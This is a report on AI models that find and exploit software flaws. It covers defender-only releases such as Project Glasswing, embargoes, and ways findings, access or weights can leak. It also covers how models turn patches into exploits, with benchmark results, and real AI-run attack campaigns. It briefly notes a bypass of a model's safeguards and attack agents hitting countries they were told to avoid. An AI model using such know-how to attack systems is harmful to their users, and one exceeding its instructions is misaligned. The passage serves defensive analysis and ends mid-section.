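# How the head start erodes when advanced AI hacking tools go to defenders first

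## What a defender-only release is and what can leak from it

In a defender-only release, the developer of an AI model that is very good at breaking into software gives it first to selected organizations, so that they can repair their software before attackers have anything comparable. Everyone else gets the model later, gets a restricted version, or never gets it. The best-documented case is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, launched on 7 April 2026 with a model named Claude Mythos Preview. The defenders' head start depends on secrecy. It shrinks if attackers learn of a flaw from the fix for it, from an employee who talks, or through a stolen password, even if the official dates stay the same.

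### The life of a software flaw

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner does not want. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the flaw to code added to OpenBSD in 1998 for acknowledging network packets. The code checked the end of a range of packet numbers but not the start. If an attacker sent a start value about two billion away from the real one, the arithmetic overflowed and the machine crashed.

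Someone who finds a flaw usually starts by making a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw, most often causing a crash. An exploit goes further and gives the attacker something useful, such as control of the machine. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit can take much more work. For example, Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. A specially built video file can trigger it, but they think the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

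Next someone has to check the finding, because AI models also produce reports of flaws that don't exist. Anthropic passes many of its candidates to six outside security firms, which reproduce each one and judge how serious it is. The maintainers, who look after the code and in open-source projects are often volunteers, receive the confirmed findings as private reports. They write a fix (a patch) and release a new version, often with a public advisory. Everyone who runs the old version then has to install the new one. The flaw is a zero-day until the maintainers issue a fix, and after that it is an N-day on every machine that has not updated. A machine's patch gap is the time between the fix becoming visible and its installation on that machine.

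Anthropic publishes a running count of these stages for the open-source flaws that its models find. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidates. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly, without the outside check, and maintainers had fixed 629 in all. That left roughly 4,100 confirmed findings that Anthropic had not yet reported to maintainers. Some will be duplicates or bugs that nobody intends to fix. The rest are real flaws that are still secret but already known to people at Anthropic and the security firms.

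### Embargoes and deadlines

After the report, the finder and the maintainers normally agree to an embargo, which keeps the flaw secret until a set date so that users can protect themselves before attackers learn of it. The embargo needs an end date because a maintainer with no deadline can leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely. In an update of 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the industry convention as publication after 90 days or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The 45 days give users time to install the fix before the details come out.

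The 90-day convention caused a dispute in 2015, according to Tech Brew, when Google held Microsoft strictly to the deadline and published a flaw. Findings are not always published when the deadline arrives, however. In June 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings on Anthropic's list that Anthropic had not disclosed after more than 90 days, and another 168 that would reach 90 days within a month.

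The disclosure deadline also depends on when the count starts. In the May update, Anthropic counts from discovery, but Carlini and colleagues promise details no later than 90 plus 45 days after the report to the affected party. The second rule is the one that binds Anthropic's own publications, and it sets no deadline for confirmed findings until someone reports them.

Anthropic will shorten its 90-day embargo for flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the new limit at 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or until a patch comes out if that is sooner. Full technical details usually follow 30 days after the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. A shorter embargo makes sense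 if flaws no longer stay secret for three months, but it puts more pressure on maintainers who are already short of time. Some have asked Anthropic to slow its reports down, and serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took maintainers two weeks to patch on average.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because it was much better than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning software flaws into working exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, and it produced 181 working exploits. Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit by morning.

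Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, bringing the total to about 50. Recipients could use the model to search their own and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and stage mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when the project was announced on 7 April, so the defenders' head start began before that date.

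The recipients initially worked under confidentiality agreements, which they had requested, according to an Anthropic spokeswoman cited by Tech Brew. Anthropic loosened the agreements in May. Recipients could then share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, within the usual norms of responsible disclosure, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Wider sharing alerts more defenders to a flaw but also increases the number of people who might accidentally reveal it.

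On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic did not publish the list, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expanding Mythos Access to 150 New Organizations* relays a Financial Times report that it included Samsung, the identity-management company Okta, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

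A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public, 63 days after Glasswing launched. This model, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for risky requests and pass anything related to hacking to a weaker model. Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those cyber safeguards. As long as the classifiers work, the public can't use the model's hacking skill. The defender-only window lasted 63 days if it ends when outsiders first get a model of this class. If it ends only when they get unrestricted hacking ability, Anthropic has never closed it, and rivals will. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many of them to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

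On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after an approval on 26 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

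Since then Anthropic has widened access in steps. In August it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. On 6 October it folded Glasswing into its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and checking reported flaws, and individuals can apply for it with a government ID. Red Team Access is for organizations that stage authorized attacks, with up to 75 approved users each. Glasswing's members moved to Specialized Access, which is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows 25 users per organization, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Organizations in the upper two tiers must attest to background checks, phishing-resistant logins, devices under their own control and limits on outgoing network traffic. In November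 Anthropic released the newest model in the line, described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only to vetted organizations, and access is still limited to them as of early December 2026.

OpenAI also restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on 30 April, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). By June it had begun testing a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with selected users, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its general model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a cybersecurity test in Anthropic's own comparison, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Each lab's score is based on a different set of tasks, so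 the comparison is loose, but it suggests that OpenAI was by then only months behind Anthropic.

### Three things that can leak

The smallest thing that can leak is a finding, meaning non-public information about one flaw, such as its location, the input that triggers it or a working exploit. Even a little information can be enough, since an attacker who knows which file to look at can skip most of the search. Developers therefore have to limit what they publish, and Anthropic's public list of findings adds details in stages. Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, the entry contains only a date and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full description. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but it lets anyone check later that the published details match it. Anthropic adds the severity once the maintainers have the report, and the project's name only when the disclosure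 window closes.

A leaked finding can no longer be used against users once the maintainers have fixed the flaw and those users have installed the fix. But an attacker who got into a network before the update may well still be inside after it.

The capability itself is much more valuable, because whoever has it can produce findings at will. It can leak as access, tools or weights. Access means the use of a model that runs on someone else's servers, and the owner of the servers can end it quickly. When the US government ordered a suspension in June, the order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company announced the shutdown for all customers the same day. People who use a model without authorization, as some did with Mythos Preview, can be cut off the same way once somebody notices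 them, but they keep whatever they found in the meantime. Since June, Anthropic has by default stored all traffic on these models for 30 days, which should help it work out what an intruder took, although some customers have an exemption.

The tools are the software and instructions that people build around a model to make it work through a large program. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple version. One copy of the model ranks every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold interesting bugs, many copies then search the most promising files in parallel, and a last copy judges whether each report is real and worth attention. Nobody can withdraw a design like that once it is public, and Anthropic gives a more developed version to qualifying customers on request. Such tools find much less without a strong model, but they let an attacker get more out of the models that anyone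 can already use.

Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model on private hardware, without classifiers, logs or an account that Anthropic could close, and can pass on copies that no one can take back. Glasswing's recipients do not receive the weights. They use the model through Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a careless recipient can leak a login but not the weights. A slower way to copy a model is distillation, which means collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. The resulting model would probably be worse than the original, but it would also be impossible to take back. Anthropic has identified large-scale distillation attempts, and Fable 5's classifiers also screen for them.

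Some forms of access give away less than others. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) places the greatest risk in direct access, where a user can steer the model toward harm. A Claude Security customer receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches for its own code. This protects the capability well but does little to protect the findings, because the list of unfixed flaws would help an attacker break into the customer's network.

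The last thing that can leak is the knowledge that something is possible. When Anthropic announced that a model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, rivals and intelligence services learned that it was worth trying to do the same. Carlini and colleagues reported that a thousand runs against OpenBSD cost under $20,000. No one can withdraw this knowledge, and in this case Anthropic released it on purpose, partly to prompt defenders to act.

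### The nominal and the effective window

The nominal length of a defender-only window is the number of calendar days it lasts. For Glasswing, counted to the release of Fable 5, it is 63 days. The effective window is the part of that time in which attackers lack the finding or the capability. For findings, it differs from one flaw to the next.

Suppose the window opens on day 0, and on day 10 a recipient finds a flaw in a library that opens image files. The recipient checks the flaw and reports it on day 17, and the maintainers publish a fix on day 31. An attacker compares the old and new versions to work out what changed, and has an exploit on day 34. A hospital that uses the library installs the fix on day 55. The effective window for this flaw lasted 34 days out of 63, and the hospital was exposed to attack for three weeks while the model was still officially available only to defenders.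 If the hospital had installed the fix on day 33, the exploit would not have worked there.

Suppose instead that someone copies the report out of an engineer's mailbox on day 20. The effective window for the flaw is then 20 days, and hospitals have no fix to install until day 31. The theft of the model's weights on day 20 would be much worse than the leak of the image library flaw, because it would end the effective window for the capability and let the attacker start looking for flaws that no defender has found yet.

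## How a patch reveals the flaw it fixes

In the image-library example, the attacker took three days to turn the published fix into a working exploit. The attacker used patch diffing, which means comparing the software before and after a fix to work out what the maintainers repaired. This requires no leak or break-in, and an embargo can't prevent it, because the maintainers have to give the fix to everyone who uses the software, and attackers can download it too.

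This is awkward for a defender-only release, because every fix that the recipients bring about also gives attackers something to work from.

### What the comparison shows

Suppose a program receives messages over a network, and each message starts with a number that gives the length of the sender's name. The program has set aside 64 bytes of memory for the name. Here is the code after a fix, much simplified, with a plus sign in front of the line that the fix added:

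```
  length = read_number(message)
+ if length > 64: reject the message
  copy length bytes from message into name
```

The old version didn't check the length the sender gave for the name. If the name was longer than 64 bytes, the program copied it anyway, past the end of the 64 bytes and into whatever was stored next to them. Anyone who sees the added line knows where the old version fails and roughly what kind of message triggers the failure. Without the patch, finding the same mistake might have meant reading hundreds of thousands of lines, with no assurance that any of them was wrong.

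Real patches are messier. A release may mix one security fix with hundreds of ordinary changes, and the new check may sit far from the code where the damage occurs. The attacker also has to work out how a message from outside can reach that code. But many security fixes add or tighten a check, and a new check is easy to spot.

When a company sells software without its source code, attackers compare the compiled programs from before and after the patch. Compilation discards the comments and most of the names, and turns the length check into a few machine instructions that compare a number with 64 and jump elsewhere if the number is larger. A decompiler reconstructs something like source code from those instructions. Another tool pairs up the functions in the two versions and lists the pairs that differ. Most of a large program stays the same between updates, so the list can be fairly short.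 A function that has gained a comparison and a jump to an error message is a good place to start.

The security company Origin studied one such case in Windows. Its tool ranked the programs that an update had changed and picked out the Microsoft Management Console, with a confidence of 0.60 at first and 0.70 after a closer look. The old version of one function checked only that it had received a non-empty file path. It didn't check the label that Windows attaches to files from the internet, so it couldn't apply stricter checks to a downloaded file than to a local one.

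An attacker who knows the flaw still has to work out how to exploit it. In the toy example, a very long name will probably crash the old program, because the program fails when it tries to use the memory that the name has overwritten. A message with such a name is a proof of concept. To take control of the program, the attacker has to know what it keeps in that memory and how it will use it, and then choose what to overwrite it with. Modern systems make this hard by shuffling the positions of things in memory each time a program starts and by refusing to run data as code. Getting past these defenses can take a second flaw that reveals memory addresses, followed by several steps that each depend on the one before. With some flaws, an attacker can never do more than crash the program.

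Triggering other flaws is almost the same as exploiting them. If the missing check is a password check, the request that triggers the flaw already lets the attacker in.

### Patch diffing before language models

Researchers automated part of this work long before capable language models existed. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues tested a system on five Microsoft programs and their patches from Windows Update. The system looked for a check that existed only in the new version. It then expressed the route through the program to that check as mathematical constraints and solved them for an input that the new version would reject and the old one would accept. This usually took minutes. The method worked best when the patch added a clear check, and many of the resulting "exploits" were closer to a proof of concept in the sense used here.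 Brumley and colleagues still concluded that sending out patches gradually was dangerous, because the first people to receive one could attack those still waiting.

For most flaws, turning a patch into an exploit stayed slow and needed specialists. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. An organization that patched within two or three weeks was therefore safe from most N-day attacks.

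According to the security company Zafran, a newer Mandiant figure for the time to exploitation fell from 63 days to less than zero over seven years. A negative number means that attackers struck before disclosure, so the figure mixes zero-days with N-days and can't show how fast anyone gets from a patch to an exploit. Measuring that requires counting from the patch's release.

### Anthropic's N-day study

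Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic did this in June 2026 with six Claude models. They used 18 security patches that Mozilla had shipped in February and March for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. For each patch, the model got a command line and a text editor on an isolated machine with no internet, along with the changed source code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld the advisory and the original bug report. They also removed the developers' test for the fix, since such a test can come close to being a proof of concept.

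In the first stage, the model had to write an input that crashed the old build but not the new one, which showed that it had hit the flaw the patch fixed. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 patches. The first crash took about 12 minutes and 13 took 40 minutes or less, but the last took around three hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the public models tested, succeeded on 11 patches, and the older Opus 4.5 succeeded on only 2.

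In the second stage, the model had to turn a crash into an exploit. The researchers hid a random secret in a file that JavaScript code should not be able to read. The exploit had to read the secret on the old build and fail on the new one. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each, and the remaining models produced none.

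Mozilla puts its fixes in a public code repository before it ships them. If an attacker had run Mythos Preview on that first fix as soon as it appeared, the exploit would have been ready 18 days before users could install Firefox 148. The median wait across the patches was 19 days. Firefox is also one of the better cases for defenders, since it downloads updates automatically and only needs a restart.

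The Windows test used 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which Microsoft had fixed in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models had no source code. They worked from the old and new compiled files, a reconstruction of the old code, a list of the changed functions with their public names, and Microsoft's short advisory. To count as an exploit, a model's program had to start with an ordinary user's access to a Windows machine and end with full control of it.

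Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the 21 flaws, all within six hours and for about $2,200 in total, or roughly $120 per crash. It turned eight of them into complete exploits for $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 reached 15 crashes, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 reached 13 each, but no public model finished an exploit. Opus 4.8 came close in several trials, where it could read and write arbitrary kernel memory but couldn't combine these abilities into full control.

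Microsoft rates how likely each flaw is to be exploited, and it had rated 14 of the 21 as less likely or unlikely. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of those 14 and a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. A shortage of skilled people used to make attacks on such flaws less likely, because an expert with a month to work would pick a more promising flaw. A working exploit now costs about $2,000 on average, including failed trials, so attackers can try less promising flaws too.

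These results are strong, but they cover only part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues ran Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own. Someone attacking the full browser would usually also have to escape its sandbox, which normally takes another flaw. The Windows flaws were all local, so they help only an attacker who can already run a program on the machine. Nobody had to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit or avoid detection. The reported times are also the fastest of three trials for each flaw, and the Windows times exclude about two hours the researchers spent preparing the decompiled code.

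I would not put much weight on the best-of-three problem, since an attacker can also run three copies.

In a separate run of 50 trials per Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview produced a crash in every trial for 7 of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

The gap between the models is a rough measure of what defenders gained when Anthropic held Mythos Preview back. With its safeguards off, as in the study, the best public model would have given attackers two Firefox exploits and no Windows exploits, while Mythos Preview produced eight of each. The restriction therefore slowed attackers who work from patches, but it did much less to stop them from locating the flaws, since Opus 4.8 could already trigger more than half of them in both tests.

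### Tests by academic researchers

University researchers have found much the same with models that anyone could use. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes K-REPRO, a system that takes a fix for the Linux kernel, sets up a virtual machine with the version from just before the fix, and lets a language model try to crash that kernel. The model can browse the code, run programs in the virtual machine and pause the kernel to inspect its memory. The researchers tested K-REPRO on 100 flaws, all known to be exploitable because they came from a Google program that pays researchers for demonstrating Linux exploits.

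With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, K-REPRO reproduced 56 of the flaws in a single run, at an average of $4 and 19 minutes per flaw, failures included. Repeated attempts on the failures brought the total to 64. A weaker model reproduced 47 and cost more because it took longer. Some of the flaws were old enough to have appeared in the models' training data, but the success rate stayed above half for flaws reported after that data ended. This was a rapid improvement. Not long before, only one team had solved the Linux kernel task in the semi-final of a US government competition for automated security systems, and the organizers left the kernel out of the final. However, Pu and colleagues stopped at the crash and did not test whether the models could go on to take control.

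Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Pocevolve*, studied JavaScript packages, the ready-made components that programmers use to build websites. Their system, PoCEvolve, first has a model infer from the patch what type of flaw it fixes and which function is affected. The model then writes candidate attacks, and the system runs them. If they keep failing, the system analyzes the failed attempts and rewrites its own instructions. In one example, one failed attempt had a long enough input, another had the right pattern of characters, and a third called the function correctly. PoCEvolve combined these parts into an attack that worked.

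With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, PoCEvolve succeeded on 58.4% of the flaws, while simply asking the model succeeded on 19.5%. With the newer Qwen3.7-Plus, simply asking succeeded on 77.9%, and the better of two versions of PoCEvolve succeeded on 85.3%. Switching to the better model therefore improved results more than adding PoCEvolve did. No configuration cost more than 25 cents per flaw on average.

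| Study | Software | Model | Flaws triggered | Full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Firefox JavaScript engine | Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Firefox JavaScript engine | Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Windows kernel | Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 | 8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Windows kernel | Opus 4.8 | 15 of 21 | 0 |
| Pu and colleagues | Linux kernel | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 56 of 100 in one run | Not tested |
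| Tran and colleagues | JavaScript packages | Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.3% | Not tested separately |

The success rates aren't directly comparable, because the flaws differ so much in difficulty. Several of the JavaScript flaws let an attacker inject commands that the server runs, so turning a proof of concept into an attack takes little extra work, whereas turning a kernel crash into an attack takes much more. Attackers who have only ordinary models should therefore do best against web software, and the first reported cases are consistent with this.

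### Patch-based exploits in real attacks

Attackers already commonly broke in through known flaws before Mythos Preview existed. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes 44.5% of the break-ins it observed on Google's cloud in the second half of 2025 to flaws in third-party software, up from 2.9% in the first half. Weak or missing passwords accounted for another 27.2%. Most of the software attacks used flaws that were already public.

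In November 2026, Google reported the first attackers it had seen turning patches into exploits with no human involved. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a framework named exploit_agent, which the analysts found on a server its operator had left exposed. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), exploit_agent continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it automatically. It used several language models, some commercial and some running on the operator's own hardware. Two months earlier, the same team had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

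The operator seems to have been a Russian speaker interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It is less clear how well exploit_agent worked. The server held data stolen from victims, but it also held scripts for guessing passwords, so the data may have come from those. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a comment in the configuration file labels the project a "pilot". Google's analysts also complain of many AI-written exploits that don't work, though their creators claim they do. Still, exploit_agent shows that somebody thought patch diffing was worth automating from end to end. Riley relays one reason that Google's analysts give: a patch limits the amount of code a model has to examine, so attackers may get more from patched flaws than from hunting for unknown ones.

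The PaperCut case involved far more victims, but the patch's role is harder to determine. PaperCut makes software that universities, companies and governments use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 it released emergency patches for two flaws that criminals were already exploiting. *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that a university's security team had given PaperCut the information it needed to reproduce the attack. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* identifies the first flaw as a missing authentication check and the second as an unsafe way of loading code. Together, the flaws let an outsider run programs on the server.

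PaperCut's first patch failed within a day, as Antipov (2026) reported in *PaperCut закрыла zero-day, но заплатка не выдержала и суток*, and the company had to issue a second. The security firm Huntress and other researchers had used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. An attacker did the same on 31 August, four days after the first patch. The threat-intelligence company GreyNoise traced the campaign to a probable Russian speaker who used AI to develop, test and launch the exploits.

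The attacker first set up a private copy of the vulnerable software to practice on. Starting from an empty workspace, the attacker was running code on a real victim's server in just under four hours. Hundreds of AI agents then attacked a list of targets, at one point breaking into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. They compromised at least 440 servers at 395 organizations in 48 countries, more than half of them in education. The agents collected credentials from 280 victims but gained full control of the internal network at only 12, according to *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026). They also broke into organizations in Russia and China, although the attacker had told them to avoid both countries.

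Those four hours are not a measurement of patch diffing, because criminals had exploited the flaws before any patch existed, and by 31 August an attacker could use the advisory and published research as well as the patch. According to the security company watchTowr, a code comparison, the wording of an advisory or even a credible rumor is often enough to rebuild an attack. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* found no new hacking technique in the campaign and concluded that AI's main effect was to save human effort. The software could work on up to 200 targets at a time and retry failures up to 100 times, which would be tedious for people.

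The PaperCut attacker used OpenAI's Codex, a tool for running coding agents, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Neither required special access, so restricting Mythos Preview to defenders could not have prevented the campaign.

### What slows patch diffing down

An organization is exposed to an N-day attack for roughly its patch gap minus the time attackers need to build an exploit. A company that patches in 7 days is never exposed if attackers need 30 days, but it is exposed for nearly the whole week if they need an hour. The hospital in the earlier example was exposed for 21 days, and an attacker who needed an hour instead of three days would have added only three more. Faster exploits therefore do the most harm to organizations that used to be safe because they patched promptly.

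Software makers can respond by releasing fixes sooner. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and can ship an urgent fix separately. Microsoft still releases most of its patches once a month, with exceptions for the most critical flaws. A monthly schedule does no harm while a fix stays secret, but once attackers can see the fix, each day of waiting helps them.

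Automatic updates shorten the next step, but Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations, still typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet, and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those devices received the patch. The delay is justified because a faulty update that reaches every machine at once can do as much harm as an attack. In 2008, Brumley and colleagues suggested sending everyone the patch in encrypted form and releasing the short key once most machines have it. Nobody could study the patch before then, but machines that were switched off would still miss it, and companies would still want to test it before installing it.

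PaperCut's customers could also take the cruder step of removing their servers from the public internet. The company urged them to do so at once, whether or not they had noticed anything suspicious. This works even when there is no patch or the patch is faulty, but only for systems that can go without outside connections for a while.

Maintainers can also try to make the patch harder to read by leaving out details or by bundling the security fix with many ordinary changes. Leaving out details seems to help only a little. PoCEvolve succeeded on 71.7% of flaws when it had a detailed report and 58.4% when it had only the patch, and Mythos Preview did well on Firefox without the advisory or the developers' test. Withholding the source code didn't stop Mythos Preview on Windows either. Bundling may work better, but none of these studies tested it, because the researchers always gave the model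 the right fix or the right file. Bundling also makes it harder for defenders to tell which updates are urgent. Tran and colleagues point out that a proof of concept helps defenders too, since they can use it to check whether their systems are vulnerable and whether the patch works.

The most lasting remedy is to have fewer flaws to patch. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most mistakes like the one in the toy example, because the program checks the length even if the programmer forgets to. Protections in the processor and operating system can block whole classes of exploits without removing the flaws. Both would make many browser and kernel patches much less useful to attackers, but rewriting old software takes years, and neither does much against logic errors. PaperCut's servers run on Java, which already prevents most memory errors, but the attackers got in through a missing authentication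 check.

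## Public commits and silent fixes in open-source projects

In the image-library example, attackers first saw the fix on day 31, when the maintainers released it. In open-source projects, fixes are often visible before release because developers write and review code in public. Thousands of the flaws that Anthropic's models have found are in open-source code, and for those the effective window can close before users can install a fix.

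### From code change to installed update

A developer submits a fix to an open-source project for review, either on a mailing list or as a pull request, which is a proposed change on a site such as GitHub. Other developers comment, and automated tests run. A maintainer then merges the fix into the project's main code, where it appears as a commit, an entry in the project's public history. Days or weeks later, the project bundles its recent commits into a release. Most people wait for the supplier of their operating system, or of a product that contains the code, to build and test a package instead of installing the release themselves.

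A fix to the Linux kernel goes through more steps than a fix in most projects. It usually enters the code tree of one subsystem, such as networking, before moving to the main kernel. Maintainers then copy it into the older versions they still support. Distributions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which package the kernel with the rest of an operating system, copy it again into their own kernels. Pu and colleagues note that this often takes dozens of days, and that maintainers have overlooked some fixes for more than half a year. Attackers can read the fix the whole time, as they can during Firefox's shorter wait between public fix and release.

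A project can avoid most of the gap between publishing a fix and announcing the flaw by preparing the fix in a private copy of the code and merging it just before the announcement. In *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert*, the security researcher Spaceraccoon describes a patch for the web framework Rails that was dated more than 300 days before the flaw's official announcement but had been in the public code for less than two days by then. However, a private fix gets no outside reviewers and can't be run on the project's public test systems.

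### Silent fixes and how to find them

Maintainers who can't hide a fix can still hide its purpose by making a silent fix, in which the commit message describes an ordinary repair or cleanup and doesn't mention security. The change itself may look trivial. For example, *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows part of a security fix for the version-control tool Git that only adds one character to a list of characters that need quotation marks around them.

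Defenders don't notice silent fixes either. Han and colleagues also describe a flaw whose fix came out in May 2023 but whose official announcement came only in November 2024. Most users had not updated by then, and attackers used the flaw widely to take over servers. Some fixes are never announced. For the BSidesSF conference talk *using ai to discover silently patch vulnerabilities in open source* (2025), the speakers had language models read the public change notes of popular projects. They found more than 600 flaws, most of which had never been reported. A quarter of the flaws were high or critical in severity.

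Software for spotting silent fixes estimates whether a commit repairs a security flaw. Classifiers are trained on past commits that people have labeled. A language-model agent can also retrieve more information before it answers. Defenders build these tools to learn which updates are urgent, but attackers can use them to choose targets.

Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, combined 20 existing collections into a dataset of more than 180,000 commits, about a third of them labeled as security fixes. They trained 270 models with up to 80 billion parameters. In the main tests, the models judged commits from projects absent from their training data, so they couldn't succeed by learning one project's habits.

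Much of the useful information was in the commit messages. Models given only the message did nearly as well as models that were also given the code. When Loose and colleagues removed the messages and limited false alarms to 0.5% of ordinary commits, every model they had trained missed at least 80% of the security fixes.

A model that misses most security fixes can still be useful to an attacker. Suppose a project makes 10,000 commits in a year and 100 of them fix security flaws. At the 0.5% limit on false positives, a model would raise about 50 false alarms and find at most 20 of the fixes. A defender who wants to install every security fix can't rely on that, but an attacker may need only one good flaw and could try every flagged commit. Pu and colleagues spent $4 per flaw to reproduce kernel flaws from their patches. At that rate, trying all 70 flagged commits would cost about $280.

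The evaluation probably also understates what attackers can do, because the models couldn't explore the project or run its code. In a sample of missed fixes with reliable labels, Loose and colleagues found that the change alone lacked the decisive evidence in 54% of cases. They also left out the strongest commercial models, because Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly matched old commits from memory to their CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalog.

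Spaceraccoon's own monitor, Vulnerability Spoiler Alert, is closer to what an attacker would build. A language model reads new commits in ten open-source projects, including their messages and some of the surrounding files, and judges whether each one fixes a security flaw. The monitor raised 152 alerts over about three months of intermittent running. 47 matched flaws that later had CVE numbers, a separate AI agent judged 64 more to be real, and 41 were false. The monitor caught 35 of the 47 before their official publication, by two days on average and almost 27 days at most. It cost about $5 a week to run. Spaceraccoon doesn't report how many fixes the monitor missed, so its detection rate is unknown. Most of the false alarms came from commits with uninformative messages, which is consistent with the result of Loose and colleagues.

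A bland commit message gives some protection against simple automated searches, but much less against a person who knows the code and reads the change.

### Dirty Frag

The independent researcher Hyunwoo Kim found the flaws known as Dirty Frag in late April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. Linux keeps recently used files in memory, where all programs share the same copy. Dirty Frag lets an ordinary user alter the shared copy of a file they should only be able to read. If that file is a program that runs with administrator rights, the user can take over the machine.

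InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* explains that Kim combined a flaw in the code for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, with one in RxRPC, a protocol that a distributed file system uses. Each flaw works on some distributions where the other fails, so together they gave Kim full control on every major distribution tested.

Kim reported the problem privately to the kernel's security team. Kernel networking developers usually fix such problems in public but discuss the security implications only on closed lists. On 5 May, the maintainer Steffen Klassert added a fix for the IPsec flaw to the public networking tree.

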